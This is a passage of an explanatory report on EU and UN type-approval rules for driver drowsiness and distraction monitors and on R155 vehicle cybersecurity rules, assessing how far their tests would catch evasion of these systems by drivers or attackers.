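| Applies from | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 for new models, 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles |
| Switches on above | 70 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Test drivers | At least 10, in the carmaker's own trials | At least 1, in the authority's spot check |
| Pass mark | Average recall above 40%, or 35% on open roads | A warning for every place tested, within three attempts |
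| Limit on false warnings | No figure | No figure |

The dates for the distraction requirement come from a 2026 act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that all new cars and vans now need the system.

### Drowsiness warnings

The carmaker runs the drowsiness trials itself, in a simulator or on the road. The drivers rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The system must warn a driver who reaches level 8 and may do so at level 7. For each driver, the carmaker calculates the share of drowsy episodes that produced a warning, then averages these shares across all drivers.

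If ten drivers each became drowsy once on an open road, a system that warned four of them would pass. Carmakers can also pass by showing statistically that the system's recall would be above 20% for 95% of drivers, or above 17.5% on open roads. The European Commission justifies these low thresholds by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and differences in how drowsiness affects people.

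The pass mark doesn't take false warnings into account. The carmaker has only a general duty to "avoid or minimise" errors. A system that sounded a warning every five minutes, whatever the driver's state, would catch every drowsy episode and score 100%, though an authority could still refuse to approve it under the general duty.

The authority's technical service, which carries out its tests, then reviews the carmaker's evidence. It also runs a test that the carmaker has proposed, in which the system should give a warning. One warning is enough to pass, and the technical service may repeat a failed test twice.

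The rule also affects how widely the evasion experiments apply. It requires systems to look for signs of drowsiness in the driving itself, such as fewer small steering corrections or more drifting within the lane, and to work without biometric information. Carmakers may add physiological measures but can meet the rule without a camera or heart sensor. The experiments on heart rate and eye closure therefore tested classifiers that the rule allows but doesn't require.

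### Distraction warnings

The distraction rule requires a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns a driver who looks down too long, generally at anything more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as a phone in the lap. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. The system may take up to 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared.

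The rules make evasion slightly harder by requiring that a brief glance up or an image-processing error not reset the timer. The system has to tolerate interruptions of at least 50 milliseconds, which is one frame at 20 frames a second. Ahsani and Khalaj's monitor restarts its count after a single misread frame, so it would have to tolerate such errors to comply. Longer interruptions may still reset the timer, because the carmaker decides how much more than 50 milliseconds to tolerate.

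In the authority's spot check, a test driver looks at up to 14 types of location in the car, including each knee, the glove box and the central display, once in each of two speed ranges. The driver keeps looking until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue. If the system misses a gaze, the driver tries again up to twice, with a different action each time. The system fails only if it misses all three attempts for the same location and speed range.

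These repeats are meant to filter out human error, but they can also let an unreliable monitor pass. A monitor that misses one gaze in five at random would miss three in a row 0.8% of the time, so it would pass all 28 combinations of place and speed in about 80% of spot checks. A monitor that consistently misread the test driver's eyes would fail, since its errors would repeat.

By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, although the carmaker can choose to allow them. So the spot check can leave out ordinary conditions that El Sahmarany and colleagues list as problems for camera monitors. The carmaker has to fill this gap in its own file, with repeated tests on a representative group of drivers and a list of the system's limitations. As with drowsiness, the carmaker has to minimise false warnings, but the rules set no limit on them.

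#### Drivers who don't want to be warned

EU drivers can silence the distraction monitor without fooling it, because the carmaker has to let them switch off either the warnings or the whole system. The carmaker may also let them switch off drowsiness warnings, but not the monitoring behind them. Both systems return to normal when the driver next starts the car, apart from a possible short grace period for drowsiness warnings. Avoiding a warning therefore takes a few button presses per trip, far less effort than any attack in the experiments.

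Some Tesla owners reportedly use doll heads to fool driver monitors. If they do this while the car is steering and braking and the driver is meant to supervise, the distraction system may already be off. It is allowed to switch itself off in that mode, provided that the assistance system has an "appropriate" monitor of its own. The distraction rule does not define "appropriate" or set a test for that monitor.

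Both regulations require a failure warning if something blocks a sensor for more than a short time. For distraction monitors, the warning must at least cover a camera that receives no light. Tape over the lens would meet that condition, but a doll's head in front of the camera would not. The rules also require carmakers to protect the failure signal against "simple unauthorised modification", or to provide a second way of checking that the system works. This requirement does not cover attempts to mislead the classifier.

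### International versions and consumer ratings

The two EU rules have become models for international ones. In March 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) committed the EU to vote for UN Regulations 182, on drowsiness, and 183, on distraction. Regulation 182 follows the EU's 2021 rule, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, and Regulation 183 follows the 2023 rule, according to the site's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The UN forum adopted both that month, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gave October 2026 as the expected time for them to take effect.

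A working group is preparing a revised drowsiness regulation, which it plans to submit in October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*. Work on distraction will not start before mid-2027. One proposal would measure false warnings by the share of all warnings that are correct, which would expose a system that warns every five minutes. The carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA oppose this proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs. OICA also argues that the science of detecting microsleeps is not yet mature enough to include it.

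Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, covers more kinds of behaviour than the EU rules do. Its *DSM Dossier Guidance* (2022) lists long and short distraction, phone use, drowsiness, microsleep, sleep and an unresponsive driver, with separate scores for warning the driver and for intervening. It also distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A monitor that tracked only the head would miss lizard movements. Including them makes the test of ordinary distraction harder, but a driver who makes them is not necessarily trying to deceive the camera.

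### Cyberattacks on the car's network

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers network security in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155. INCIBE-CERT's *Vehicles Cybersecurity Regulations 2024 Guide* (2024), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes compliance with R155 as a condition for selling vehicles in the EU from July 2024.

R155 regulates how a carmaker manages risk and largely leaves the choice of technology to the carmaker. The carmaker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each vehicle type, put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval. It must also take measures to detect and prevent attacks, keep monitoring cars on the road, and report at least once a year on whether its protections still work.

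An annex lists threats that every risk assessment has to consider, and several match attacks covered in earlier sections. For some of these threats, R155 also names a protection:

| Threat in the annex | Protection |
| --- | --- |
| Flooding the CAN bus | Measures to detect and recover from it "shall be employed" |
| Malicious messages on the internal network | Measures to detect them "should be considered" |
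| Accepting information from an untrusted source | The vehicle "shall verify" that messages are authentic and intact |
| Tampering with monitoring systems | Access control, and possibly comparing data from different sources |

R155's wording is weakest for forged messages on the internal network, the main problem that learned detectors try to solve. The general duty to detect and prevent attacks still covers these messages, but R155 doesn't require a learned detector or any other particular method, and it sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate. The text doesn't rule out a timing-based detector that misses every masquerade, provided the carmaker can justify it as proportionate to the risk.

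Each approval authority sets its own minimum performance requirements. It must share them with other authorities through a secure database, and those authorities can comment or ask for a common interpretation. Carmakers could therefore face different standards in different countries, at least until the authorities agree on one.

#### Whether R155 reaches evasion

The annex does not mention machine learning or inputs altered to mislead a classifier. Its closest example is a magnet that distorts a gearbox sensor's reading. But the risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk", and published experiments make it hard to argue that evasion of a learned detector is irrelevant. A carmaker that lists this risk must treat it.

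The authority checks documents and then tests a sample of the protections the carmaker has documented, focusing on high risks. If the carmaker rates evasion as a low risk or leaves it out, the authority may never test for it.

R155 also complicates Barletta and colleagues' suggestion to retrain a detector during an attack. The carmaker must notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance, and the authority can ask for further assessment. Retraining that changes which messages a detector flags would probably count as such a change. Barletta and colleagues' 100 seconds of training would then be a small part of the time needed to get a new detector into cars.

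These duties are not about to change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the next amendment is due for a vote in March 2027 and is meant to clarify the regulation's scope.

### Standards and the AI Act

Carmakers often prepare for R155 by following ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the requirements of the two as closely matched. R155 does not require compliance with either ISO/SAE 21434 or ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It mentions the first only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know, and does not mention the second.

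The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses evasion more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems to withstand inputs designed to make a model err. As adopted, the Act does not apply this requirement directly to systems covered by the General Safety Regulation, but it amended vehicle law so that the Commission must take such requirements into account in certain future rules. The European Parliament and Council list the Act among the amendments in the August 2026 version of the General Safety Regulation. The drowsiness and distraction rules predate the Act, and their tests do not require systems to withstand such inputs.

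### Cooperative drivers and documented attacks

Unlike the evasion experiments, the approval tests do not measure how much knowledge, time or change to the input someone would need to suppress a warning. Participants in a drowsiness trial learn to report their sleepiness honestly, and the driver in a distraction check looks where instructed. The drowsiness pass mark could also hide a serious weakness, because a monitor that caught 90% of drowsy episodes in its trials could lose half its recall to an attack and still exceed the required 40%.

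Adding a driver who deliberately tries to evade the monitor to the distraction check would need little new equipment, since the authority already has a car, cameras and an instructed driver. The rules would have to define reasonable effort for the evading driver, because no monitor can withstand every disguise. They would also have to limit false warnings, so that a carmaker couldn't pass by making the monitor warn constantly.

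R155 already gives authorities a real vehicle on which to test intrusion detectors, which the Milan researchers did not have. An authority that included evasion in its sample of tests could check both whether the detector missed an altered message and whether that message still affected the car.
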